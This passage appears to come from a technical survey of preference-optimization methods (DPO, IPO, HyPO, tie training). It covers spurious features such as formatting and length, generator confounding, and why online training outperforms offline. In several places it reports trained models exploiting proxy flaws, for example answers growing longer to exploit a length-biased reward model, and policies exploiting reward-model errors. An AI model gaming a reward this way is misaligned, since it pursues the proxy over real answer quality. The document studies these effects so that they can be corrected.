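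The developer knows which model wrote each answer, but the training loss does not use that information, just as it did not use the weekday in the Monday experiment. An analyst could not adjust for the generator either, because overlap fails completely. Every answer from the large model is a winner, so there are no losing answers from that model to compare with the winners.

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, argued that a model can learn from the difference in quality within a pair even when the preferred answer is weak. They found that pairs from two models of different sizes could work about as well as pairs ranked by a judge. The developers of Olmo 3, an open model, also used the method. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, tested it on more models and found much smaller gains.

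### Guessing the label from one feature

Suppose the large model uses bullet points in a share $p_c$ of its answers and the small model in a share $p_r$. Someone who sees only the bullet points has to guess which answer in a pair is the preferred one. If only one answer has them, the guesser picks that answer, and otherwise tosses a coin. When the two models write independently, the guess is right with probability

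$$p_c(1-p_r) + \tfrac12\big[p_c\,p_r + (1-p_c)(1-p_r)\big] = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12(p_c - p_r)$$

If the small model uses more bullet points, the guesser should pick the answer without them, so its accuracy in general is $\frac12 + \frac12|p_c - p_r|$.

If 80% of the large model's answers and 30% of the small model's have bullet points, only the preferred answer has them in 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of pairs. Both answers or neither have them in 38% of pairs, and a coin flip picks the preferred answer in half of those. Choosing the answer with bullet points, and flipping a coin otherwise, is therefore right in 56% + 19% = 75% of pairs, and collecting more pairs doesn't change this.

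A feature like this can easily count for more than quality. Suppose the large model is correct 70% of the time and the small one 50%, and that correctness is unrelated to bullet points. Guessing the preferred answer from correctness alone is right only 60% of the time. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives each feature a reward equal to the logarithm of its odds ratio between the two models, which is log(4 ÷ 0.43) = 2.23 for bullet points and log(2.33 ÷ 1) = 0.85 for correctness. With these rewards, a wrong answer with bullet points is predicted to beat a correct answer without them 80% of the time.

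A small average gap can hide large gaps within subjects. If the large model uses more bullet points in mathematics and fewer in programming, the overall gap may be zero even though a guess based on bullet points is right 75% of the time in each subject. A language model can tell the subject from the prompt, so it can learn a different shortcut for each subject.

A varied pool of generators weakens the shortcut, because the same model can write the preferred answer in one pair and the rejected answer in another. The formula then depends on the average gap, where opposite gaps cancel. Curci and colleagues point out that pooling cannot remove some gaps. If stronger models generally write longer answers, preferred answers will be longer on average whichever models are in the pool. Two answers sampled from the same model have no generator gap.

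### What single pairs taught

OLMo2-1B is an open language model with about a billion parameters. In its original preference data, many models wrote the answers and another language model judged them. Curci and colleagues kept the prompts but replaced the answers with new ones from a single pair of models, and repeated this with five different pairs. Both models in each pair came from the same family, and the larger one always wrote the preferred answer. The table shows how many percentage points DPO changed OLMo2-1B's scores by on tests of instruction-following (IFEval), truthfulness (TruthfulQA) and mathematics (MATH-500 and GSM8K).

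| Training data | IFEval | TruthfulQA | MATH-500 | GSM8K | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many models, ranked by a judge | +7.8 | +4.5 | +0.6 | +6.3 | +4.8 |
| One pair of models, average of five pairs | −0.3 | +0.3 | −1.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 |

The averages for the five pairs ranged from −0.9 to +0.7, so an unlucky choice of pair does not explain the result. Six other models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, also gained more from the original data than from answers by Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B. For three of the six, the data from that Qwen3 pair lowered the average score.

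The original data had both a judge and more generators, so the comparison changes two things. A judge can prefer the small model's answer when it is better, but the size rule always labels the large model's answer as preferred. In the example above, the small model is right and the large one wrong in 0.3 × 0.5 = 15% of pairs, and the size rule mislabels all of them. Some of the 4.9-point difference may therefore come from wrong labels.

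Length is the most obvious shortcut in the new data. The preferred answer was longer in about 82% of pairs from the two Qwen3 combinations and 87% from Gemma 2, compared with 55% in the original data. But it was longer in only 48% and 44% of pairs from the two OLMo2 combinations, and those combinations did no better. Training also used a version of DPO that divides each answer's log-probability by its length, so length alone is an unlikely explanation.

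They then tested whether formatting alone could predict which answer was preferred. They described answers to GSM8K problems by eleven features, such as bold text, numbered lists and the symbols around the final result, and trained a simple classifier on them. For an OLMo2 pair with almost no length difference, the classifier separated preferred from rejected answers with an AUC of 0.83. For another pair, picked as an extreme case, the AUC was 1.00, which means perfect separation.

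The course of training fits this explanation. During training, the models ranked the preferred answer above the rejected one about 27 percentage points more often with single-pair data than with the original data, yet they scored worse on the benchmarks. They had learned a feature that predicted the label well but did little to improve their answers. Even without a shortcut, though, a judge's labels are probably harder to fit than a fixed rule based on which model wrote each answer.

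None of this proves that formatting caused the poor scores. Curci and colleagues thought it impractical to control every relevant feature across such varied prompts. A feasible partial test would be to strip the formatting from all the answers, train again, and see how much of the loss in scores disappears.

Instead, they varied the number of generators without adding a judge. One dataset combined answers from the models in the single-pair experiments. Another used nine models, sorted into three tiers by benchmark scores, and always took the preferred answer from the higher tier. The table shows the average change over seven benchmarks, in percentage points.

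| Trained model | Single pairs | Same models, mixed | Nine models | Original data with judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | +0.55 | +0.79 | +1.45 | +3.18 |
| Gemma2-2B | +0.82 | +1.21 | +2.00 | +3.83 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | +0.15 | +0.11 | +0.54 | +2.64 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.14 | +0.49 | +0.06 | +0.52 |

The nine-model pool helped three of the four models, but for each of them it closed less than half of the gap to the original data. Most of the benefit was in instruction-following. On the other six benchmarks, the nine-model pool averaged about 0.4 points higher than single pairs with Qwen2-1.5B and Gemma2-2B, but 1.1 points lower with Qwen1.5-4B and 0.3 lower with Mistral-7B. The nine models also differed in quality from the earlier ones, so the column with the same models mixed is a cleaner test of diversity, and it shows gains of at most 0.4 points over single pairs. Diversity seems to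 help a little, and the judge may account for much of the rest. The researchers did not try either pool on OLMo2-1B.

### The two conditions for learning a spurious feature

In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) worked out when DPO comes to rely on a spurious feature, such as bullet points. They assumed a log-linear policy, in which the log-probability of an answer is a weighted sum of its features plus a term that is the same for every answer to the prompt.

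Suppose each answer has one core feature, such as accuracy, and one spurious feature, such as bullet points. For each pair, let $d_c$ and $d_s$ be the winner's value of each feature minus the loser's. Let $\theta_c$ and $\theta_s$ be the changes DPO makes to the reference policy's weights on these features. The pair's margin is $m = \theta_c d_c + \theta_s d_s$, which measures how far training has moved the model toward the winner.

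Each pair pushes the weights in proportion to $1-\sigma(\beta m)$, which for small margins is close to $\frac12 - \frac{\beta m}{4}$. Training settles where the pushes average to zero for both features:

$$\mathbb{E}[d_c\,m] = \tfrac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}[d_c], \qquad \mathbb{E}[d_s\,m] = \tfrac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}[d_s]$$

Solving these two equations for the spurious weight gives

$$\theta_s = \frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\mathbb{E}[d_c^2]\,\mathbb{E}[d_s] - \mathbb{E}[d_c d_s]\,\mathbb{E}[d_c]}{\mathbb{E}[d_c^2]\,\mathbb{E}[d_s^2] - \mathbb{E}[d_c d_s]^2}$$

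The first term in the numerator gives the mean condition. If winners have more bullet points than losers on average, $\mathbb{E}[d_s]$ is positive, and DPO favors bullet points from its first step. The second term gives the leakage condition, in which the spurious feature is correlated with the core feature across pairs.

Leakage can teach a model to avoid a feature that winners and losers have equally often. Suppose accurate answers tend to have bullet points, and winners are usually more accurate than losers. Winners should then have more bullet points. If they have the same number as losers, the model learns to avoid bullet points, because winners have fewer than their accuracy predicts.

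Moya and colleagues prove that either condition "generically" produces a nonzero weight, meaning in all but special cases. In one important special case, raters judge only by accuracy, and bullet points follow accuracy with some unrelated noise, so that $d_s = k\,d_c + \text{noise}$. Then $\mathbb{E}[d_s] = k\,\mathbb{E}[d_c]$ and $\mathbb{E}[d_c d_s] = k\,\mathbb{E}[d_c^2]$, and the two terms cancel exactly. Once the model takes accuracy into account, bullet points add no information about the winner. This is why more data would eventually solve the problem of correlated scores in the UltraFeedback experiment.

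A confounder prevents this cancellation because it makes the spurious feature help predict the label even after accounting for the core feature. If bullet points and accuracy are unrelated within each model's answers in single-pair data, then $\mathbb{E}[d_c d_s] = \mathbb{E}[d_c]\,\mathbb{E}[d_s]$, and the numerator becomes $\mathbb{E}[d_s]$ times the variance of $d_c$. This is zero only if the two models use bullet points equally often, or if they differ in accuracy by the same amount in every pair. The cancellation can also fail without a confounder if the model measures the core feature poorly, because the spurious feature then supplies some of the missing information.

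More data from the same source does not change the weight, because the formula depends only on averages over that source. Moya and colleagues therefore split the error in later use into two parts. One is estimation error, which shrinks as the dataset grows. The other depends on how the spurious feature's relation to quality changes between training and use, and it remains even with unlimited data.

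They also trained small neural networks on simulated preferences and tested them on pairs in which the spurious features pointed to the worse option. Accuracy stayed near 25%, below the 50% expected from guessing, even as the number of training pairs grew from 2,000 to 128,000.

The spurious weight does no harm while the feature has the same relation to quality as in the training data. But a language model changes that relation when it starts writing, because it can put bullet points in a wrong answer as easily as in a right one.

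### Length, the first feature to get a remedy

Researchers first dealt with this problem for length. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that DPO strongly exploited the preference for longer answers in its training data, and proposed a correction. It subtracts a charge of $\gamma$ per unit of length from the reward in the RLHF objective. Repeating the derivation of DPO with that charge gives the loss

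$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{h_\theta(x,y_w)}{h_\theta(x,y_l)} + \gamma\big(|y_w| - |y_l|\big)\Big)\Big]$$

where $|y|$ is the length of an answer. When the winner is longer, the extra term accounts for part of its victory, so the model has less to learn from the pair. When the winner is shorter, the model has more to learn. In tests on summaries and dialogue, the correction improved win rates by up to 20% after adjustment for length.

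*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes two later remedies: SamPO, which compares the two answers on equal numbers of tokens, and a method that adds explicit length instructions to the prompts. The method in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) produced answers 10–40% shorter and improved performance. Dividing by length, as Curci and colleagues did, is now common.

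Each of these remedies requires the developer to name the feature in advance. A correction for length does not adjust for bold text, and in the OLMo2 pairs formatting can identify the preferred answer well when length cannot.

### Training on ties

Moya and colleagues propose a remedy that leaves the DPO loss unchanged. They add ties to the training data, meaning pairs of equally good answers that differ in style, and choose the "winner" of each tie by coin toss. Averaged over both outcomes of the toss, a tie between answers A and B contributes the loss

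$$-\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(m) + \log\sigma(-m)\big], \qquad m = \beta\log\frac{h_\theta(x,A)}{h_\theta(x,B)}$$

Here $m$ includes the factor $\beta$. The loss is lowest at $m=0$, where training has given neither answer an advantage. Because the two answers are equally good, training on the tie changes only the weights of the stylistic features.

Ties reduce a spurious weight without removing it entirely. Let $t$ be the share of ties in the training data, and let $v$ be how much the style features vary within ties relative to ordinary pairs. In the simplest version of the theory, the remaining share of the spurious weight is at most

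$$\frac{1-t}{(1-t) + t\,v}$$

With 30% ties, at most 70% of the weight remains when $v=1$ and at most 32% when $v=5$, so strong contrasts in style help much more.

The main test on a language model used invented hotels. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determined which hotel was better. Other details, such as the building's age and the size of the lobby, did not affect quality, but the better hotel almost always looked better on them. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-1B on 5,000 comparisons between these hotels, with or without ties, and tested it with the irrelevant details scrambled or reversed.

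| Training data | Details as in training | Details scrambled | Details reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| With ties whose irrelevant details follow quality | 91.2% | 81.9% | 76.9% |
| With ties whose irrelevant details differ as much as possible | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |

Ties made up 30% of the training pairs in the last two rows. In a separate series of runs, using 10% ties raised accuracy on reversed details by 11 points, half the gain from using 50%.

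With the best ties, accuracy was higher on reversed details than on scrambled ones, although reversal sounds worse. This is probably because reversed details are only slightly worse when the better hotel's lead is small. If the model gives them less weight than price and distance, they reduce that lead without overturning it. Scrambled details can by chance be bad enough to overturn a narrow lead.

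*On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) reports that adding ties to ordinary DPO lowered performance in translation and summarization, and proposes new losses that avoid this. Those ties were pairs of answers judged about equally good, not pairs built to contrast in style. Choosing the preferred answer at random in such pairs may mostly add noise. The hotel test measured only which hotel the model ranked higher, so it does not show how ties affect the quality of written text.

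### Choosing which ties to use

A tie has no effect on training if the model is already indifferent between the two answers. Its effect is proportional to $\tanh(|m|/2)$, which is 0 at $m=0$, about 0.24 at $m=0.5$ and 0.96 at $m=4$. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) therefore selects ties by $|m|$. The developer first trains a model on the ordinary pairs and uses it to compute $|m|$ for every candidate tie. The developer then trains a new model, from the original starting point, on the ordinary pairs and the ties with the largest $|m|$.

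A large margin does not guarantee a useful tie, because reducing one stylistic weight can increase another as the remaining weights readjust to fit the ordinary pairs. The researchers prove that the rule is the best one that uses only the margins, if the style differences follow a particular normal distribution and the ties have little total weight. They also tried a more computationally demanding rule that estimates each tie's full effect from the model's gradients. It did about as well as the simple rule on hotels and worse on a second task, which used emojis.

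The emoji task used real pairs of safe and unsafe answers, with the safe answer always preferred. The researchers inserted up to eight small blue diamonds into each answer and nearly always gave more to the safe one. In the test, they nearly always gave more to the unsafe one. To make a tie, they paired a safe answer with a copy that had no diamonds.

Llama-3.2-1B reached 68.4% accuracy on the reversed emoji test with 500 selected ties and 59.3% with 500 random ones. On a new version of the hotel task, the figures were 92.1% and 74.6%, and 300 selected hotel ties did better than 750 random ones. The advantage of selection shrinks as the budget approaches the full set of candidates, because both methods then use the same ties.

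The new hotel task also has a hidden confounder, a random part of each hotel's quality that does not appear in the text. It affects both which hotel wins and how attractive the irrelevant details look, so the model can use those details to learn something about quality that it could not learn from price or distance. Ignoring them should lower accuracy somewhat while the old pattern lasts. In a simpler simulation with the same property, training on all the ties lowered accuracy on ordinary test pairs from 86.0% to 84.2%.

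### Changing style and nothing else

Both papers on tie training assume that someone can change an answer's style without changing its quality. Deleting blue diamonds meets this condition, but shortening an explanation may remove something a reader needed. If it does, the pair isn't a tie, and choosing the preferred answer by coin toss trains the model to ignore the missing content. Moya and colleagues found in simulations that near-ties still work when the difference in quality is much smaller than the difference in style. Moya, Matlia and colleagues acknowledge that natural preference data would need edits that preserve quality, but leave open how to make them.

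Making approximate ties doesn't require choosing a stylistic feature. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes pairing two answers with a question that neither addresses. Both are then equally useless, whatever their style, and the reward model learns to score them equally. This method covers many features at once, but a model might learn to ignore style only in irrelevant answers.

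A developer could also ask a judge to find answers of equal quality, but the judge's own biases then affect which answers count as ties. If a judge that favors long answers rates a long and a short answer as equal, the long one will tend to have worse content. Training on such pairs teaches the model that length can make up for worse content. Commenters on the post *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF trained AIs generalize better* agreed that ties can reduce reliance on whatever fools a quick check of quality, but cannot improve the model beyond what the most careful available check can detect. Tie training therefore doesn't remove a rater bias that the careful check shares.

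*Style-Debiased DPO* (Yamamoto and Kawahara, 2026) uses a judge in this way to teach models new facts. Its preferred answers are reference answers and its rejected answers are the model's own, so here too they come from different writers. In about two-thirds of the pairs, the model's answer was factually right and differed only in style. On such pairs, ordinary DPO lowers the probability of correct answers along with the model's style, and ordinary DPO did not improve accuracy in the paper's tests.

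One method uses a language model to check each rejected answer against the facts. Pairs with a real error keep their labels, while pairs that differ only in style get the opposite labels and a weight of $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of pairs with errors. If 100 of 300 pairs have errors, the weight is ½. Those 100 pairs then push the model toward the reference style as strongly as the other 200 push it away, so only the factual difference remains.

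On AToKE, a test of facts that change over time, the trained model answered 98.2% of questions correctly, including questions about what used to be true. As a side effect, reversing labels lowered the probability of the marker that ends an answer, and the model repeated itself endlessly until the researchers excluded that marker from the loss.

Coin tosses only shrink the style weight, whereas reversed labels are meant to cancel the mean difference exactly. This cancellation is guaranteed only at the start of training, and only if the style difference is the same in every pair. Reversed labels also make the judge's mistakes more harmful, because if the judge passes a wrong answer as correct, the reversed label trains the model to prefer that answer.

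### Confounders that nobody can list

Recommendation data also have confounders that are hard to name in advance. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Distributionally Robust Generative Recommendation*, give the example of the COVID-19 lockdowns, which raised demand for medical and fitness products at the same time. A model trained on the purchases could learn that people who want one also want the other. They also found that DPO made a recommender suggest popular items even more often and obscure ones even less.

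Their method, CausalDPO, is unrelated to the Causal DPO of Le and colleagues. It clusters the training examples, treats each cluster as a different environment, and penalizes the model for behaving differently across environments. In tests on four kinds of change between training and use, it improved results by 17% on average. However, the clusters come from the text of the prompts and answers, so a confounder that isn't reflected in the text cannot affect them. The penalty may also suppress real differences in what people want in different circumstances.

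### Other offline objectives

How often a model's answers show a shortcut also depends on the training objective. In the example where 80% of preferred and 30% of rejected answers have bullet points, supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers would teach the model to use them 80% of the time. DPO would amplify the contrast between the two sets, as in the warm-answer example. If bullet points are the only difference and the reference policy uses them half the time, DPO with $\beta=0.1$ would make the model use them almost 100% of the time.

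Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO) trains on single answers marked as desirable or undesirable instead of pairs. It makes desirable answers more likely and undesirable ones less likely, relative to the reference policy. This suits thumbs-up data, but KTO can learn the same shortcut of favoring bullet points, because they are more common among the desirable answers.

In 2025, researchers compared supervised fine-tuning, DPO and KTO on mathematical reasoning, instruction-following under constraints, and answering questions about a supplied document. They planted correlations in the data at strengths of 10% and 90%. In some datasets a superficial feature was correlated with the right answer, and in others the examples covered only a narrow range of cases. Performance often fell at the higher strength. DPO and KTO were relatively robust in mathematical reasoning, while supervised fine-tuning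 held up better on more complex tasks that depend heavily on context, such as the document questions. No objective was best on all three types of task, so a developer cannot rely on the choice of offline objective to remove a shortcut in the data.

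## Online and offline training on the same preference data

Online RLHF usually scores the model's new answers with a reward model trained on the logged preferences, so it adds answers but no human judgments. It often produces a better model than offline training on the same data. Most of the evidence suggests that this advantage comes from coverage, and none of it shows that online training removes hidden confounding.

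### One loss, two sources of answers

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, compared the two approaches at Google DeepMind. They used the loss from identity preference optimization (IPO), a relative of DPO:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\log\frac{h_\theta(x,y_w)}{h_\theta(x,y_l)} - c\Big)^2\Big]$$

As before, $h_\theta$ is the factor by which training has multiplied an answer's probability. DPO can always lower its loss on a pair by widening the margin between winner and loser, whereas IPO's loss is lowest at a fixed margin $c$. The loss works with pairs from any source. The offline runs used pairs from a stored dataset. In the online runs, the model being trained wrote both answers, and a preference model picked the winner.

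Tang and colleagues used four public datasets: OpenAI's comparisons of summaries, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets, and votes from Chat Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots. For each dataset, they trained a "golden" preference model with 11 billion parameters on the human choices, then used it to relabel every pair and treated its labels as the truth. The offline policy trained directly on these labels. The online method first fitted a smaller "proxy" preference model to the same labels and used it to judge new answers, so it used no preference information that the offline method lacked. The golden model also determined each policy's win rate against a fixed strong policy on 2,048 prompts.

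The researchers compared policies at equal KL divergence from the starting model, a measure of how far training had moved each policy. With both methods, the win rate rose as the divergence grew, then fell because the policies had begun to exploit errors in the proxy or quirks of the stored data. Online training generally won more often at the same divergence. It also reached a higher peak on all four datasets, with the largest leads on summaries and helpfulness. Tuning does not explain this, since the online runs used one fixed group of settings and the offline results came from a search over many. The researchers did not equalize the amount of computation, which is higher for online training.

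Relabeling the data also removed any hidden confounding. The golden model applied one rule to the text of each pair, so a rater's unrecorded traits could not affect the new labels. If the original human choices were confounded, the golden model learned the distortion, which then became part of the experiment's ground truth. The gap between online and offline training must therefore have another cause, and the experiment could not test whether online training corrects for confounding in logged data.

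### Five explanations for the gap

Online training might outperform offline training because the model sees a wider range of answers. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved every pair from an online run, with the proxy's labels. Training offline on these pairs in their original order repeats the online run, because the model receives the same data at every step. When they shuffled the pairs, most of the advantage disappeared on every dataset except Chat Arena, even though the data were the same. Light shuffling did little harm. The answers evidently need to come from a recent version of the model, but not necessarily the latest.

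The stored answers might also be too poor to learn from. The researchers replaced them with pairs written by the final online policy, which was much better, and had the golden model label them. Offline training on these pairs improved the starting model only slightly. It worked better when one answer in each pair came from the starting model. This shows that good answers alone are not enough, although it doesn't isolate the effect of quality, because the better answers were also less like what the starting model would write.

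Another possibility is that the proxy judges pairs more accurately than an offline policy does. A policy can serve as a judge if we count the answer whose probability training raised more as its choice. Offline policies reached about 70% accuracy on the training pairs, and the proxies 70% to 90%. However, among the offline runs, accuracy had little relation to the win rate. The online policies wrote better answers but classified the stored pairs no better than chance. Tien and colleagues found a similar mismatch in robots between a reward model's accuracy and the behavior it produced.

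IPO pushes winners and losers apart, so Tang and colleagues also tried a loss that only trains the policy to imitate the winner. The gap between online and offline training remained, except on the Chat Arena data. With this loss, shuffled online data did about as well as online training, so the range of answers may matter more when training does not push any answer down. Finally, they tried policies with up to 11 billion parameters and found that the gap narrowed only slowly with size.

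The stored winning answers became less likely in all the runs, most sharply in the offline ones, which helps explain what goes wrong offline. A loss based on the margin between two answers can fall while both become less likely, as long as the loser declines faster. The probability they lose goes to other answers, and the offline loss does not depend on which ones.

### Global and local coverage

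Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, proved that DPO can fail when the reference policy never writes some of the possible answers. In their counterexample, the reference policy writes answers A and B half the time each and never writes a third answer, C. Raters choose A over B two times out of three, and $\beta = 1$. The best policy then writes A two-thirds of the time and B one-third. But a policy that writes A 20% of the time, B 10% and C 70% has the same DPO loss, even if C is gibberish, because the loss depends only on the ratio of A's probability to B's.

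Online RLHF would not settle on that policy. It samples from the model during training, so C would appear in the samples, and the KL penalty for an answer that the reference policy never produces is infinite. A real language model gives every text some probability, so the penalty is finite. If the reference policy produced C one time in a million, the bad policy's KL divergence from it would be about 9, and online RLHF would settle on the bad policy only if it raised average reward by more than 9 points.

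Coverage conditions state how much protection each method needs. Song and colleagues assume that the stored answers came from the reference policy. Global coverage requires a number $C_{\text{glo}}$ such that, for every policy $\pi$,

$$\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} \le C_{\text{glo}}$$

Global coverage requires that no policy produce any answer more than $C_{\text{glo}}$ times as often as the reference policy does. Local coverage requires the same bound only for policies within a given KL divergence of the reference policy, with a constant $C_{\text{loc}}$ in place of $C_{\text{glo}}$. This condition is weaker, so $C_{\text{loc}}$ is never larger than $C_{\text{glo}}$ and can be much smaller.

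Let $\varepsilon$ be the mean squared error of the learned reward on answers from the reference policy. Song and colleagues prove that DPO falls short of the best policy by at most a constant times $C_{\text{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, and online RLHF by at most a constant times $C_{\text{loc}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. Without global coverage, DPO has no guarantee. Local coverage is enough for online RLHF because its policy cannot move arbitrarily far from the reference policy. If the reward model's scores stay between $-R$ and $R$, the trained policy's divergence from the reference policy is at most $2R/\beta$, since a larger penalty would outweigh any possible gain in reward.

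That limit can be loose. With $R = 5$ and $\beta = 0.1$ it is 100, well above the divergences of 45 and 69 that DPO reached in the paper's summarization tests. Song and colleagues also note that $C_{\text{loc}}$ can grow exponentially with the permitted divergence. The theorem shows that the two methods need different conditions, but it doesn't predict the size of the gap in practice.

A fall in the probability of the stored answers can help or harm. In another example from the paper, three equally likely answers are evenly spaced along one scale, and the policy can only shift probability smoothly along it. Suppose the log contains only the first two, and raters prefer the second. If training makes the second answer 2.7 times as likely as the first, the third becomes 2.7 times as likely as the second. The probabilities are then about 9%, 24% and 67%, so even the preferred answer has fallen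 from about 33% to 24%. This shift helps if the third answer is the best. But if the scale measures a spurious feature, such as length, the model has moved toward an extreme that no rater judged.

### Adding the model's own answers to DPO

Song and colleagues' remedy, hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), trains on the stored pairs with the ordinary DPO loss and adds a KL penalty estimated from the model's own answers:

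$$\min_\theta\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) + \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Computing the penalty requires only the new answers' probabilities under the two models, so HyPO needs neither labels for those answers nor a reward model. In the three-answer example, it would penalize the policy that writes C.

On a summarization task, a model with 2.8 billion parameters won 50.5% of comparisons after HyPO and 44.4% after DPO. Its divergence from the reference policy was 49 after HyPO and 69 after DPO. HyPO's win rate was still lower than those others had reported for PPO. With Llama 3 8B, DPO lowered the score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO scored 8.09, almost the same as the starting model. On AlpacaEval, which compares answers to everyday requests, both methods improved on the starting model, HyPO by more.

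He, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Ultra-DPO*, also add the model's own answers to DPO, but usually with the opposite effect. Their extra term changes the probability of each new answer $y$ in proportion to

$$(\beta_1 - \beta_2)\log h_\theta(x,y)$$

where $\beta_1$ is the usual DPO setting and $\beta_2$ a separate penalty on new answers. If $\beta_1 < \beta_2$, the term pulls the model back toward the reference policy, as in HyPO. If $\beta_1 > \beta_2$, it makes answers that training has already favored still more likely. He and colleagues got their best results with $\beta_1 > \beta_2$. On Anthropic's data, GPT-5.2 preferred the resulting model's answers to those of the starting model 87.8% of the time, compared with 84.3% for DPO. When $\beta_2$ approached zero, the model moved much further from the reference policy and its win rate fell.

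Neither HyPO nor Ultra-DPO collects new human judgments. HyPO limits how far a biased log can move the model, but it also limits useful learning. Ultra-DPO moves the model further in the direction the logged preferences favor, even if that direction results from a confounder.

### How current the answers must be

In a newer theory, coverage changes during training. In each round of on-policy DPO, the current model writes a batch of answer pairs, a judge labels them, and the model is trained on the batch with DPO before the next round. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, show that a large enough first batch brings the model closer to the best policy. Its next answers are then more like that policy's, so comparing them gives more information about the remaining errors.

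They work with policies whose log-probabilities are linear in a set of features, as Moya and colleagues did. Let $C$ measure how poorly the starting model's answers cover those of the best policy, $R$ limit the size of the feature weights to be learned, and $\varepsilon$ be the permitted error in those weights. Leaving out constants and slowly growing factors, offline learning in the worst case needs at least

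$$n_{\text{off}} \approx \frac{C}{\varepsilon^2}$$

labeled pairs, while on-policy DPO needs about $\ln(R/\varepsilon)$ rounds, each with the larger of $C$ and $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ pairs. With $C = 10{,}000$, $R = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this comes to a million pairs offline and five rounds of 10,000 on-policy. Poor initial coverage makes each round more expensive, but it no longer multiplies the cost of precision.

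Fixed data can also help if the developer designs it well. Kim, Yun and colleagues prove that two rounds are enough when half of each batch comes from the current model and half from a distribution computed in advance to vary the features as informatively as possible. That distribution would be hard to construct for real text, because the calculation requires a known list of features and has to be solved separately for each prompt.

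In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how much it matters when a model learns from answers written by an older copy of itself. They kept two copies of Llama 3.1 8B, one that wrote answers and one that learned from them, and copied the learner's weights to the writer every $s$ training steps. Training is fully online at $s = 1$ and offline if the writer is never updated. A program checked mathematics results against known solutions, and an existing reward model, Athene-RM-8B, scored answers to everyday requests. The table shows results from separate models trained on each task. GRPO, in the last row, is an online algorithm that compares each answer's score with the average for a group of answers.

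| Training | MATH-500 accuracy | AlpacaEval win rate | Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 27.3% | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 53.2% | 38.2 |
| DPO, $s=10$ | 57.2% | 81.6% | 43.0 |
| DPO, $s=1$ | 58.7% | 83.1% | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 75.2% | 54.3 |

Updating the writer every ten steps gave most of the benefit on two of the three tests. In mathematics, even updating it every 100 steps ($s = 100$) worked as well as fully online training. This agrees with Tang and colleagues' finding that light shuffling does little harm.

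The mathematics result also shows that the online advantage can arise without confounding. A program labeled the answers by checking their results, so an annotator's mood or preference for warm answers could not affect the labels, yet online DPO still beat offline DPO by five points. Both versions took their labels from the same source, so the difference came from the answers they were trained on.

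On everyday requests, the online models also exploited a fault in the labels. Athene-RM-8B tends to favor long answers, and the models' answers generally grew longer during online and semi-online training. Lanchantin and colleagues therefore adjusted for length when choosing which saved version of each model to keep. The model trained online only on everyday requests also got worse at mathematics, falling from 47.4% to 35.0% on MATH-500.

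The online advantage is less consistent when the reward model is trained on the same preference data as DPO. He et al. compared the methods this way using Qwen2.5-7B, and neither offline nor online training was consistently ahead. On Anthropic's data, offline DPO won 84.3% of comparisons with the starting model, online DPO 81.7% and GRPO 81.6%. On UltraFeedback, their win rates were 69.1%, 68.9% and 74.2%, respectively. By contrast, *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) reports that iterative DPO, with labels from a preference model trained on the offline data, consistently beat offline DPO.

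Offline DPO has one advantage in such comparisons, since it learns from the original labels while the online methods learn from a reward model's estimates of them. Tang and colleagues' online runs had the same disadvantage and still outperformed the offline runs, but most of the policies were about a tenth the size of Qwen2.5-7B, and the gap narrowed as the policies grew.

### The same distorted optimum

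Better coverage brings a model closer to the optimum that the labels define. Hidden confounding moves that optimum. To separate the two problems, suppose a log is unlimited in size and covers every answer, but a hidden confounder has shifted how often answers win. Let $r(x,y)$ be the reward that random assignment would have revealed, and $b(x,y)$ the shift. Wins in the log then follow

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2\mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) + b(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) - b(x,y_2)\big)$$

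DPO fits these frequencies when $\beta\log h_\theta(x,y)$ equals $r(x,y) + b(x,y)$, apart from a constant for each prompt. A reward model trained on the log learns $r + b$, also apart from a constant. Online RLHF then maximizes that score minus the KL penalty, and the exact solution from the derivation of DPO applies with $r + b$ as the reward. Both methods arrive at

$$\pi(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{(r(x,y)+b(x,y))/\beta}$$

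*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) proves that, without a shift, the two methods do equally well given unlimited data, perfect optimization, and models flexible enough to represent both the reward and the best policy. The proof doesn't depend on why raters chose as they did, so it also holds for $r + b$.

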